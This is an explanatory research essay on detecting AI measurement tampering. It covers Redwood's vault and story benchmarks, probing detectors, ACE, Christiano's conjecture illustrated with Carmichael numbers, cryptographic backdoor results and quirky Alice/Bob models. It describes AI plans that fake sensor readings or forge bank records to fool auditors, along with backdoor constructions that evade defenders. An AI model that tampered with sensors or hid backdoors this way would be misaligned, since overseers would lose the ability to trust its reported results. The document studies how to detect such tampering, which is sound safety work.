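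The larger difficulty is that all of these methods start from a model of how the sensors behave without tampering. Engineers know $H$ because they built the grid and understand the physics of electricity. Overseers have a similar model for the vault's camera and pressure plate, since a diamond that stays put should produce good readings on both. But when a capable AI carries out a complicated plan, they may not know which combinations of readings a genuine success would produce.

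The residual check can find conflicts only if there are more independent readings than unknown quantities. The vault's three scales measure two unknown weights, so there is one reading to spare. Suppose the owner suspects that the AI put a third object on the floor, away from the two small scales, for a legitimate reason. With three unknown weights and three scales, every possible set of readings fits some combination of weights (if the third weight may be negative, as the linear model allows), so the residual is always zero. Each innocent explanation that overseers cannot rule out uses up a sensor in this way.

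Another option is to try to learn the relationships between sensors from data. *The More the Merrier* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2020) did this for a simulated chemical plant that shuts down when its reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals. The paper looked for extra measurements that the plant did not need for normal operation but that moved together with the important ones. Pressure in the separator, another part of the plant, had a correlation of 0.96 with reactor pressure. A detector that used only the reactor's sensor missed a falsification that drove the plant to shut down, but one that also used the separator's sensor quickly caught it. Adding an unrelated sensor did not prevent a shutdown. When the adversary controlled both related sensors and stayed below the alarm level, the deviation was too small to do much damage.

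For an AI system, the trusted set could supply such data, and a predictor trained on it would learn how honest readings vary together. But in the chemical plant, past relationships between sensors still held because the plant kept doing the same job. People want capable AI systems partly because they may find methods nobody has tried. A new method may change how the sensors relate to one another even when it works perfectly, and a detector trained on the old pattern would report a conflict.

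Challenges, too, require a model of how an honest system would respond, which is easy to specify for the sum of two digits and hard for a research proposal. Overseers also need a way to act that the AI does not control. Control engineers assume that the controller is honest and the sensors may be corrupt. In the vault, the AI is the controller, so the owner would have to operate the lamp from outside the system and keep the AI from learning when it will flash.

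## Do detectors trained on partial tampering recognise complete tampering?

Engineers who know $H$ can calculate which readings are consistent with each other. Overseers of a capable AI would have to rely on a predictor that has learned this from data, and hope that its internal activations differ when the readings are fake. Roger and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether the activations differ in 2023. They trained detectors without any correct labels for the untrusted set, then scored them against hidden labels.

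### Four datasets and their predictors

Failed tampering tends to leave strong evidence in two of the four datasets, the vault programs and the GPT-4 stories. In the other two, the rewritten texts ("text properties") and the programs with test cases ("function correctness"), sensor readings often conflict for reasons other than tampering.

| Dataset | Training cases | Fake positives among them | Predictor (parameters) | AUROC, single readings | AUROC, "all readings good" |
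|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | 25,000 | 8% | CodeGen (350 million) | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 13% | Pythia (1.4 billion) | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 2% | MPT (7 billion) | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 4.5% | CodeGen (2 billion) | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The last two columns measure how well the predictors forecast the readings, not how well anyone detected tampering.

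The vault programs come from 29 easy and 76 hard code templates. Each program combines one to four protector actions with three to five robber actions. Trusted programs use only easy templates, which never produce good readings when the diamond is gone. Redwood's researchers made eight versions of the dataset, each omitting a random quarter of the hard templates, to see how much the results depended on particular tricks.

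GPT-4 wrote the stories and also answered the questions about what the auditor would find and whether the money was really in the bank, so the dataset's ground truth is GPT-4's opinion. In one fake positive, an AI has two months to make $5 billion. It plans to forge the bank's website, get a security certificate for the forgery, send the auditor a phishing email and invent a network of transactions. Other stories were included to make detection harder. In these, the AI earns the money through hacking, identity theft or forgery, so a detector that reacted to crime in general would flag them even though the money is real.

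The text dataset has only about 100 fake positives in its training data, and its predictor must predict what a text will contain after another model rewrites it. In the function dataset, each case contains a problem description, five to ten tests and a program, and the trusted programs have at most four lines. Most of the problems are easy ones written by an AI, because even a model with 16 billion parameters had difficulty predicting test results for the human-written problems alone.

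### How the detectors work

Redwood's predictors compute a separate list of activations for each position in a text. They use the lists at marked positions to predict individual readings, and the list at the last position to predict whether all the readings will be good. The probes also use the list at the last position, because that seemed the most likely place to find information about the outcome.

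Roger and colleagues compared their detectors with two simple baselines. The first is a new model trained only on the trusted set to predict whether all readings will be good. This works if it is easier to learn whether the diamond is there than what the sensors will report. The second uses the full predictor, trained on both sets, and scores each plan by the predicted probability that all readings will be good. If the predictor is less confident about tampering plans than about honest ones, fake positives will get lower scores.

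Probing for evidence of tampering, the method based on botched attempts, trains a linear probe to separate conflicting cases from the trusted set. In the vault data, the conflicting cases are 3,000 programs and the trusted set is 5,000. The probe computes a weighted sum of the predictor's activations, and the developer leaves the predictor unchanged.

Adding untrusted cases with all bad readings to the clean group worked about as well as leaving them out on the vault dataset, but not on the stories. Adding untrusted cases with all good readings did not work, probably because this labels every fake positive as clean. Adjusting the whole model as well as the probe worsened results on the vault and text datasets.

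Dirtiness probing compares trusted and untrusted cases in which all readings are good, so it makes no use of conflicts. In the vault data, it compares 2,500 trusted programs with 10,000 untrusted ones, of which 8,000 are real positives and 2,000 are fake. The training labels do not distinguish real positives from fake ones, so the probe can only learn what makes an untrusted case look unfamiliar. Roger and colleagues hoped that fake positives would look more unfamiliar than real ones.

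Probing after concept erasure (PACE) addresses a problem with the trusted set. There, "the diamond is safe" and "all readings are good" are always true together, so an ordinary probe may learn the wrong one. PACE tries to remove the wrong one first. It averages the activations over untrusted cases with all good readings, subtracts the average over the other untrusted cases, and scales the difference to length 1 to get a direction $n$. It then replaces every list of activations $z$ by

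$$z' = z - (z \cdot n)\,n$$

On the untrusted set, a linear probe can no longer predict from $z'$ whether all the readings will be good. The developer then trains a new probe on the trusted set, hoping it will use whatever information about the diamond remains. But four out of five untrusted vault programs with all good readings do have a diamond, so $n$ probably carries some information about the diamond too, and removing $n$ discards it. This would explain why PACE beat the other probes only when Redwood's researchers raised the number of fake positives relative to real ones.

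The fourth technique, exclusion fine-tuning, trains the forecasts of individual readings on every case but never trains the overall forecast on untrusted cases where every reading is good.

To find out how well a detector could do, Roger and colleagues also trained a linear probe with the correct labels for the untrusted set. Real overseers would not have those labels, so this ground-truth probe serves as a ceiling. The researchers also used the correct labels to choose which techniques to include in the main part of the paper, so the published scores may somewhat overstate how well the techniques work.

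### The scores

On the vault, the evidence probe reached 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. PACE had a higher average than exclusion fine-tuning but varied more between versions of the dataset. All four beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues describe these results as close to the ground-truth probe in one place and as not close in another. No detector can score above 1, so the evidence probe was at most 0.07 below the ground-truth probe, which is close for a method that uses no correct labels from the untrusted set.

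The stories have a ceiling near 1, and the detectors fell further short of it. Oliver Daniels, who has criticised Redwood's definition of tampering, later retested the evidence probe with several co-authors. Their paper, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), gives Redwood's original scores as 0.95 for the vault and 0.86 for the stories. When they trained their own predictors and probes, they got 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect the difference comes from the random starting point of the predictor's training and the order of its data, but they can't rule out something more substantial and warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly.

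To illustrate what such differences could mean in practice, we can assume that the scores of real and fake positives form two bell curves of equal width, and that the overseers set a threshold that lets 5% of fakes through.

| Evidence probe | AUROC | Chance that a fake outscores a real positive | Real positives rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 2023 | 0.86 | 14% | 55% |
| Vault, 2023 | 0.93 | 7% | 33% |
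| Stories, 2025 | 0.961 | 3.9% | 20% |
| Vault, 2025 | 0.985 | 1.5% | 8% |

At 0.86, the overseers would throw away more than half of the genuine successes. At 0.93, they would lose a third, but the filter would still be useful. It would reduce the share of fakes among the vault's untrusted programs with all good readings from one in five to about one in 55.

Overseers would have to choose the threshold without knowing which cases are fake. Roger and colleagues did this on the vault by fitting two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, treating the lower curve as the fakes, and choosing a threshold meant to let 5% of them through. The evidence probe let through 3.8% of the fakes and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. The researchers expect choosing a threshold to be harder with real data, where the fakes may form several clusters instead of one.

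Results on the other two datasets were worse. On the text dataset, the evidence probe was notably better than the baselines but much worse than the ground-truth probe. On the function dataset, the baselines beat all of the more elaborate techniques, which surprised Roger and colleagues. The ground-truth probe also did poorly there, though still much better than the baselines.

| Dataset | Does failed tampering leave strong evidence? | Best detector in 2023 | Gap to the ground-truth probe |
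|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Yes | Evidence probe | At most 0.07 |
| Generated stories | Yes | Evidence probe | Up to 0.14 |
| Text properties | No | Evidence probe | Large |
| Function correctness | No | Simple baselines | Large |

On the stories, a probe that Redwood's researchers trained on the trusted set, using the full predictor's activations, did worse than guessing. It scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rate fakes above real positives. A plausible reason is that the probe learned to recognise plans that will satisfy the auditor. An AI that forges every record may be more certain to satisfy the auditor than one that has to earn a billion dollars, so the fakes would score higher.

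### Conflicts or better predictors?

In the table, detectors did best on the two datasets where failures leave strong evidence, which is consistent with the argument about botched tampering. Those two datasets also had the most accurate predictors, and a detector can only use information that the predictor has computed. Better predictors alone might therefore explain the ranking, and four datasets are too few to separate the two explanations.

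Redwood's researchers also ran the vault test with weaker predictors, replacing CodeGen with Pythia models of 410, 160 and 70 million parameters that were trained on much less code. The smallest predicted readings with an AUROC of 0.87. The programs were the same and failed tampering left the same conflicts, but every detector and the ground-truth probe did worse. With these models, the results also depended heavily on which templates each version of the dataset left out. So the quality of the predictor matters even when the structure of the task stays the same. The structure may still matter, since a weak predictor may be unable to represent it.

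The text dataset poses a different problem for the argument. Conflicts there are poor evidence of tampering, yet the evidence probe still beat the baselines. Perhaps the method works under weaker assumptions than Redwood's. In a fake positive, several unrelated conditions happen to add happiness, predictions and a film reference to the text. In many conflicting cases, similar conditions add only one or two of these features. A probe that learned to recognise such conditions from the conflicting cases would help detect the fakes. On this view, conflicting cases are useful if they often share a cause with complete fakes, even if they are also common in honest cases.

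The function dataset is weak evidence either way. Its conflicting cases and fake positives are all incorrect programs, so they share a cause in the same loose sense. The failure there more likely occurred because the predictor never computed whether the program was correct.

The successful probes must have learned more than whether the readings disagree. The readings agree in every real and every fake positive, so a probe that had learned only that would score about 0.5, not 0.93.

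The probe could still be using a related shortcut, picking up the probability the predictor assigns to conflicting readings. Suppose the predictor gives an honest plan a 97% chance of all good readings and a 3% chance of all bad ones. It gives a tampering plan a 97% chance of all good readings and a 3% chance of conflicting ones. The baseline that uses the overall forecast scores both plans at 0.97, but a probe that picks up the predicted chance of conflict separates them easily.

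The expected chance of a conflict would shrink as predictors improved, so a probe that relies on it could stop working, while a probe that responds to the tampering itself could keep working. The published scores fit either explanation. Scoring each case by the predicted chance of a conflict alone would show whether the evidence probe does better.

Two further experiments on the vault partly answer this question. In one, Roger and colleagues tested the detectors on programs that used the hard templates excluded from training. The detectors did about as well as they had on programs with familiar templates, so they hadn't simply memorised particular tricks. However, the same people wrote all the templates and may have repeated themselves.

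In the other experiment, Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and the words common in the templates, with random letters. The predictors' AUROC fell by at most 0.02, and the detectors scored about the same as before. They take this as a hint that the models mostly find patterns in the data that don't depend on knowing Python. If so, the detectors may be recognising regularities in how the dataset was built, which a real AI's tampering would not necessarily share.

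### Detectors that ignore conflicts

The dirtiness probe is a more direct problem for the structural argument, because it scored 0.91 on the vault without using any conflicting cases. The evidence probe scored only 0.02 higher, and its vault score changed by more than 0.02 when Daniels and colleagues repeated it. The vault result therefore gives little reason to think that conflicts make detection possible. The stories support the argument somewhat better, because the dirtiness probe and PACE did worse than the evidence probe there.

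The choice of test cases may have helped the dirtiness probe. In half of the data that Redwood's researchers generated, the diamond was safe but someone had also rigged a sensor or left a decoy, so at least one reading would have been good even without the diamond. The researchers kept these cases in the training data but removed them from the test set, reasoning that a developer could discourage tampering equally well with a detector of missing diamonds or a detector of rigged sensors.

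That choice is reasonable for training an AI not to tamper, but it removes the real positives that look most like fakes. The remaining real positives contain no successful tampering, while every fake contains tricks that cover all three sensors, so a probe that only detects unfamiliar code could score well. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a detector is responding to the diamond or to the tampering. The detectors that scored best might raise a false alarm when the diamond is safe but one camera in the vault is rigged.

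Exclusion fine-tuning was supposed to test the argument about causes, but its result is even harder to interpret, because a simplified version without a step the theory depends on scored 0.90, against 0.89 for the full method. The simplified version trained the overall forecast on everything except untrusted cases with all good readings, and it did not train the single forecasts on those cases. Training the single forecasts there is supposed to make the model keep its clues about tampering separate from its estimate of whether the diamond is safe.

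A simpler explanation fits both scores. In the remaining data, every example of tampering ends with at least one bad reading, so its overall forecast should be "not all good". A model could learn from these examples that tampering predicts failure and apply this to complete fakes, without needing a shared outcome variable. Conflicting cases may still be important for this learning, since they provide many of the examples of tampering. The result therefore weakens the evidence for the argument about causes more than the evidence for the argument about botched attempts. Exclusion fine-tuning did not work on the other three datasets.

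### ACE and a single label

Redwood's benchmark attracted little follow-up work in its first years. The main exception is a paper by Daniels and colleagues, which tests a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They designed it for a general problem in machine learning, in which two features always occur together in the labelled data but not always in other data. For example, a training set might contain only waterbirds photographed on water and land birds photographed on land. A classifier could learn to recognise either the bird or the background, and we could not tell which from the labels.

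The vault has the same form, with the diamond in place of the bird and the readings in place of the background. ACE trains two classifiers, both of which must give the right answers on the trusted set. On the untrusted set, one should learn to track the diamond and the other the readings. For each untrusted case, let $p$ be the first classifier's probability that the outcome is good and $q$ the second's probability that all the readings are. ACE calculates $(1-p)\,q$, picks the $k$ cases where this is highest, and trains the classifiers to disagree about them more confidently by reducing

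$$L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} \big[\log(1 - p_i) + \log q_i\big]$$

If the classifiers start with $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.7$ for some program, that program contributes 0.87 to the sum. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, its contribution falls to 0.21. Cases outside the top $k$ add nothing, so the classifiers can still agree on them. The formula rewards disagreement only when it pairs a bad outcome with good readings, which is the pattern of a fake positive. The formula also determines which classifier to use as the detector.

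Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on the vault and the stories. ACE treats the untrusted set as unlabelled and ignores the readings there, including every conflict. On the vault it scored within 0.01 of the evidence probe's 0.985. On the stories it did substantially better than the baselines, but the evidence probe scored higher on both datasets. An older method, DivDis, encourages the two classifiers' answers to be statistically independent across the untrusted set. It also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE. Independence is a poor fit for the vault, where the readings match the diamond's actual presence or absence in about 90% of untrusted programs.

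ACE also reduces the three readings of a trusted case to a single label, good or bad. Both of Redwood's arguments require at least two bits of measurement, but ACE nearly matched the best detector on the vault without exploiting conflict or agreement between sensors. It relied on a trusted set, a pool of unlabelled harder cases and an assumption about how often the two features disagree. This is encouraging for detection, since Daniels and colleagues suggest that such methods might work on an AI too careful to leave traces of failed attempts. But it makes the vault a weaker test of the structural claim, because a detector can do well there for reasons unrelated to having multiple sensors.

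One weakness of ACE is that the developer has to set a minimum share of untrusted cases on which the classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set it to 10%, and about 10% of their untrusted cases were fake positives, but real overseers would not know that figure. In separate tests on image and text datasets, a version with the minimum set at 50% did badly when the true share was lower. Developers can estimate the share from how the loss on held-out data changes with the setting, but the paper's rule for doing so is somewhat ad hoc, and Daniels and colleagues chose the cut-off knowing the right answers.

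The two classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, because they can use any feature that leaves their answers on the trusted set correct. In the vault, they might disagree about programs with long loops, which would give the owner no information about the diamond. Daniels and colleagues note that this risk is greater in tampering datasets because the untrusted cases differ from the trusted ones in many ways besides tampering.

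They did not test ACE on the text or function datasets, where failed tampering leaves no strong evidence. If ACE closed the gap there too, conflicts between the sensors would seem to help detection only slightly. If it failed there while the evidence probe kept its lead on the stories, Redwood's structural claim would have better support than the 2023 scores give it. All of these experiments also used fixed datasets, in which no AI had any incentive to avoid the detector.

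## Can two causes of the same prediction always be told apart?

Redwood's detectors caught most of the fakes in the Python vault, but that is weak evidence about other kinds of tampering. Overseers can use a difference between two causes only if a program can find it with a practical amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center's plan to flag good readings with an unfamiliar cause therefore depends on the conjecture that whenever two mechanisms are sufficiently distinct, an efficient program can determine which one produced a given output. "Efficient" roughly means that the running time grows manageably as the problem gets larger, instead of doubling with every extra bit.

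Writing for the Alignment Research Center in 2022, Paul Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of this conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He knew of no counterexample, which would be a function that can output 1 for two clearly distinct reasons, with no known efficient way to tell which reason applies to a given input. But he considered this weak evidence for the conjecture. The conjecture covers every circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and much else, and it is hard to search for counterexamples when nobody can say exactly what "distinct mechanisms" means.

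It seems odd that hidden structure could affect a circuit's output and still be undetectable, which favours the conjecture. However, some calculations depend on structure that they never spell out. Suppose a manager makes a square table of workers and jobs, with a random number wherever a worker can do a job and a zero everywhere else. The table's determinant is almost certainly nonzero if the manager can give every worker a different job they can do, and zero otherwise, so the manager can learn that an assignment exists without finding one.

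### A number that passes for prime

Christiano's best candidate for a hard case comes from testing whether a number $n$ is prime. The Fermat test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. For example, $2^7 = 128$ leaves 2 when divided by 7. Most other numbers fail, and those that pass by luck usually fail with a second choice of $a$. The number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes with $a = 2$ but fails with $a = 3$.

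A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass Fermat's primality test for every $a$. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because $a^{561}$ and $a$ always leave the same remainder when divided by 561. To see why, recall that if a prime $p$ does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $p$. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponents $p-1$ are 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So $a^{560}$ also leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of these primes that does not divide $a$, which means $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If the prime does divide $a$, both leave 0. The remainders therefore match for all three primes, and so they match for 561. This is a different reason from the one that makes a prime pass, which is that it has no smaller factors.

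In the analogy, a prime number stands for a safe diamond, a Carmichael number stands for a complete fake, and passing the test stands for good readings on every sensor. A predictor that worked like the Fermat test would follow the same steps to predict good readings whether the diamond was safe or completely faked.

Even when fakes are rare, a search with an extra requirement can find mostly fakes. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so 99.4% of the numbers that always pass the test are prime. But suppose someone searches this range for a number above 5 that always passes and ends in 5. No prime above 5 ends in 5, so the search can find only 1105 and 2465, both Carmichael numbers. Similarly, an AI that searches for a cheap or quick plan with good predicted readings may find mostly tampering if honest plans are rarely cheap or quick.

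The AI could find the fakes without recognising them, by trying plans until one passed. Christiano calls this situation extremely weird, because the predictor in some sense would not "know" whether the diamond was there and could not answer honestly even if it tried. He still thinks the problem is worth solving, since the result could be an AI that competently disempowers humanity without knowing it.

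A better test does distinguish 561 from a prime. The Miller-Rabin test starts with $a^{n-1}$ and keeps halving the exponent for as long as the remainder is 1. If $n$ is prime, the first remainder other than 1 has to be $n-1$. With $a = 2$ and $n = 561$:

| Exponent | Remainder of the power of 2 | Remainders possible for a prime |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 1 | 1 |
| 280 | 1 | 1 or 560 |
| 140 | 67 | 1 or 560 |

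The last row shows that 561 is not prime. Squaring 67 gives 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. This would be impossible if 561 were prime, because $67^2 - 1$ equals 66 × 68, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. 561 divides the product but neither 66 nor 68. Only 10 of the 560 possible choices of $a$ would result in 561 passing the test.

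### Learning the weaker test and never the stronger one

This example doesn't refute the conjecture, because an efficient way to distinguish the two causes exists. Christiano worries that training might still find only the Fermat test. Mathematicians knew that test long before they found, in the 1970s, an efficient one that catches Carmichael numbers. The stronger tests look similar to Fermat's but are somewhat more complex, and there is no obvious automatic way to convert one into the other. If the training data contained no Carmichael numbers, both tests would get the same score, so training would not favor the stronger one.

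Christiano would be more hopeful if someone could describe a stronger test as a small change to the Fermat test, for example by specifying which of its parts to randomise. Describing the change would take fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself, which would suggest that training could find the stronger test about as easily as the Fermat test.

The best prospect may be a test that replaces the number $a$ with the expression $a + X$. If $n$ is prime, $(a+X)^n$ and $a + X^n$ match after division by $n$. For $n = 3$,

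$$(a+X)^3 = a^3 + 3a^2X + 3aX^2 + X^3$$

and the two middle terms disappear because 3 divides them. For 561, the term in $X^3$ does not disappear, because its coefficient is not a multiple of 3. Writing out all 562 terms would be slow for large numbers, so the practical version sets $X^r = 1$ for some small $r$, which folds the terms together.

An automatic method for making such changes would have to rediscover a fact about primes that nobody knew until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers. Christiano thinks this would be hard. So even if an efficient discriminator exists for every case of tampering, developers may have no way to get it from the predictor they trained.

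### What else would fail

If no efficient discriminator can recognise some kind of tampering, that is a problem for other approaches to AI safety too. Developers might reward a reporter for answering truthfully about the diamond, but training cannot find a discriminator that does not exist. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could help if a discriminator exists and training gives the model no reason to learn it, but it could not help if there is none.

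Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, would also work less well. If the best plans come from a predictor whose forecasts nobody can break down into reasons, the debaters cannot explain why a plan works. Christiano thinks debate might at least fail safely, by producing weaker AI systems instead of ones that tamper. But a large enough gap in capability could still be catastrophic if other developers used the opaque predictor and nobody coordinated to stop them.

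Recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to help them evaluate other AI systems, is somewhat more promising. It could work if people and their assistants can protect the sensors against an attacker with better predictors. Christiano adds that developers might be able to cope with all these difficulties for a long time, possibly even when the systems are fairly superhuman.

### Three fallbacks

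Christiano describes three ways to prevent tampering if the conjecture is false. One is to use redundant sensors and AI help to make corrupting the sensors harder than doing the job. AI systems that plan with an opaque predictor would then be competing against all the other AI systems, which might be on the overseers' side, rather than against unaided people.

A less demanding option is to rule out only accidental tampering and look for signs of deliberate tampering in the policy. One objection is that, however strong the sensors were, a policy could find by chance the simple plan of building another AI to do the tampering. But the second AI would still have to tamper deliberately, and its computation might show signs of this. Christiano also found no easy way to turn the primality example into a counterexample to this approach, which suggests that recognising deliberate tampering in a policy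 may be a different problem from recognising it in a predictor.

The remaining fallback is to establish that the AI knows what it is doing. Researchers would define knowledge so that a dangerous AI would count as knowing that it was disempowering people. They would then build detectors for any tampering the AI knows about, and verify that it understands its situation well enough for the detectors to work. One reason for hope is that "is prime" has little internal structure and resembles a raw fact about the world, whereas a vault has doors, lenses and wires. A predictor that models how these parts work may be unable to confuse a safe diamond with a faked picture. Developers could also monitor how hard it is to get the AI to answer questions about the world honestly, and treat an increase as a warning. Christiano presents this as more of a vague catch-all than the other two.

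### What theorists have proved about backdoors

Theorists have made more progress on a related problem. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger while behaving normally on almost every other input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors through a game with four steps:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ that answers yes or no.
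2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the complete description of the function, just as overseers can read that of their own predictor. In both problems, the task is to decide whether one particular output came about normally. The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender could only guess.

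A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every game if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs and trains a new function to copy the results. The defender repeats this several times, and raises the alarm if most of the copies disagree with the suspect function on the input in question.

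The copies work because each one usually trains on too few inputs to encounter the backdoor. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the two functions disagree on one input in a million. Each copy can then train on about 200,000 inputs, and the proof limits the defender's chance of error to about 1.5%. If the functions disagree on one input in 10,000, each copy can train on only about 2,000 inputs, and the proof gives no useful limit on the chance of error.

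For defenders with limited time, Christiano and colleagues prove that whenever an efficient program can learn a class of functions, an efficient program can also defend it. But they also prove that, if certain cryptographic tools exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all circuits of manageable size, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

Their construction starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker "punctures" the key at the trigger, so that it still gives the right output for every other input but reveals nothing about the output for the trigger. The backdoored circuit contains this punctured key and the wrong output for the trigger. The attacker then scrambles both circuits, using a method that prevents anyone from efficiently distinguishing the scrambled versions of two circuits that behave identically.

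A third circuit, with the punctured key and the right answer for the trigger, shows why the defender can't do noticeably better than guess. This circuit behaves exactly like the original, so the scrambling makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in the stored answer for the trigger, and without the full key, the right answer looks as random as the wrong one. With the full key, the task would be easy, because the defender could calculate the right answer and compare.

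This theorem comes close to refuting the 2022 conjecture but does not, because an efficient discriminator exists for any particular backdoored circuit. A program could compare each input with the trigger. The theorem rules out a general method that works efficiently on every circuit, given only the circuit. A method that used more information could still succeed. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests that records of how a model was trained could play the role of the secret key. It also says that ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise, though a trained network may well be hard to read in a looser sense.

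*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers a more limited attacker, who can only corrupt the labels in a model's training data and cannot choose the function directly. An efficient program can learn to recognise the trigger of any backdoor installed this way, so scrambling is no longer an obstacle. This case is closer to that of a predictor, which learns about tampering from data. But overseers would still need suitable examples to learn the difference, and the original problem is how to get reliable labels for tampering.

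### Looking at how the answer came about

The copying defence is also a poor model for AI oversight, because a fresh model trained the same way might learn the same bad behaviour. Christiano and colleagues are more interested in "mechanistic" defences, which examine how the function computed its answer. They have one for decision trees, which check one input bit at a time and follow branches to a leaf that contains the answer.

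The defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that an input reaches, which takes no longer than running the tree once. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth $d$ with probability $2^{-d}$, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of random inputs reach a leaf at depth 20 or deeper. A backdoor that affects almost no other inputs will probably send the trigger to a very deep leaf, so the defender can recognize the trigger by that depth.

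Thomas Read's example shows why similar checks may fail on other functions. The original formula outputs 1 if the last two of its 20 input bits are both 1. Read's backdoored version gives a different answer on only one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, nineteen 1s followed by a 0. It computes its answer through a long chain of simple steps. Each step receives every possible combination of its own inputs at least one time in eight, so a detector that examined the steps one by one would find nothing unusual. But rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes a part that outputs 1 on only one input in 524,288.

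This suggests detectors that compare a predictor's activations with normal ones could fail, because a computation can be abnormal as a whole even if every step looks familiar. Under a standard assumption, no efficient program can learn circuits with few layers. Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for these circuits, and the question still appears to be open in December 2026.

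### Does every coincidence have an explanation?

The plan to compare causes also requires explanations to exist. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposed a precise conjecture about this. It was based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

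The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of $3n$ bits into a different string of the same length. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing such an output, so the chance that none does would be about

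$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about 1,000 of them should produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 1 in $10^{445}$. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice about it. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, none does. The advice is meant to describe the structure behind the coincidence, as "this circuit flips every bit" would in the example. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it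 has none. Most complexity theorists doubt that. Allowing the program to be wrong about 1% of random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker.

In the vault, the camera and the pressure plate agree far too often for chance to explain, so the same idea suggests there is a short explanation for the predictor's matching forecasts. But the conjecture supports only part of the plan, because it does not imply that anyone can find this explanation efficiently or that the explanation would not also cover a fake. If the conjecture proved false, the Alignment Research Center says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

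As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. The center suspects that if it is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A counterexample may therefore be more likely than a proof to settle the question. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a slightly weaker version of the conjecture, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions.

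The older conjecture about distinguishing mechanisms is even further from being resolved, because it still has no precise statement to prove or refute. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it uses the word "mechanistic" without a clear definition.

### Models that answer as Alice or as Bob

Experiments can at least show how well current methods distinguish causes in real models. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a fallible rule when it mentioned Bob. For example, if Bob's rule were to name a country's largest city as its capital, the model would be right about France and wrong about Australia. When the rule gives the right answer, the model answers the same way for Bob as for Alice, but for a different reason.

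A detector was trained on easy questions answered for Alice as examples of normal behavior, then had to flag Bob's answers to hard questions. A simple method reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but every normal prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed by recognizing the name alone. EleutherAI's researchers then replaced the two names with sets of Alice-like and Bob-like names and kept the names in the test questions out of the detector's training data, which made detection harder on several tasks.

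Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of their detectors measured how unusual a model's activations were. A common one calculated the distance from the average activations on trusted questions, adjusted for how much normal activations vary in each direction. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. The table gives the best score on each task among detectors trained only on trusted questions:

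| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction and multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition (remainders of sums) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 |
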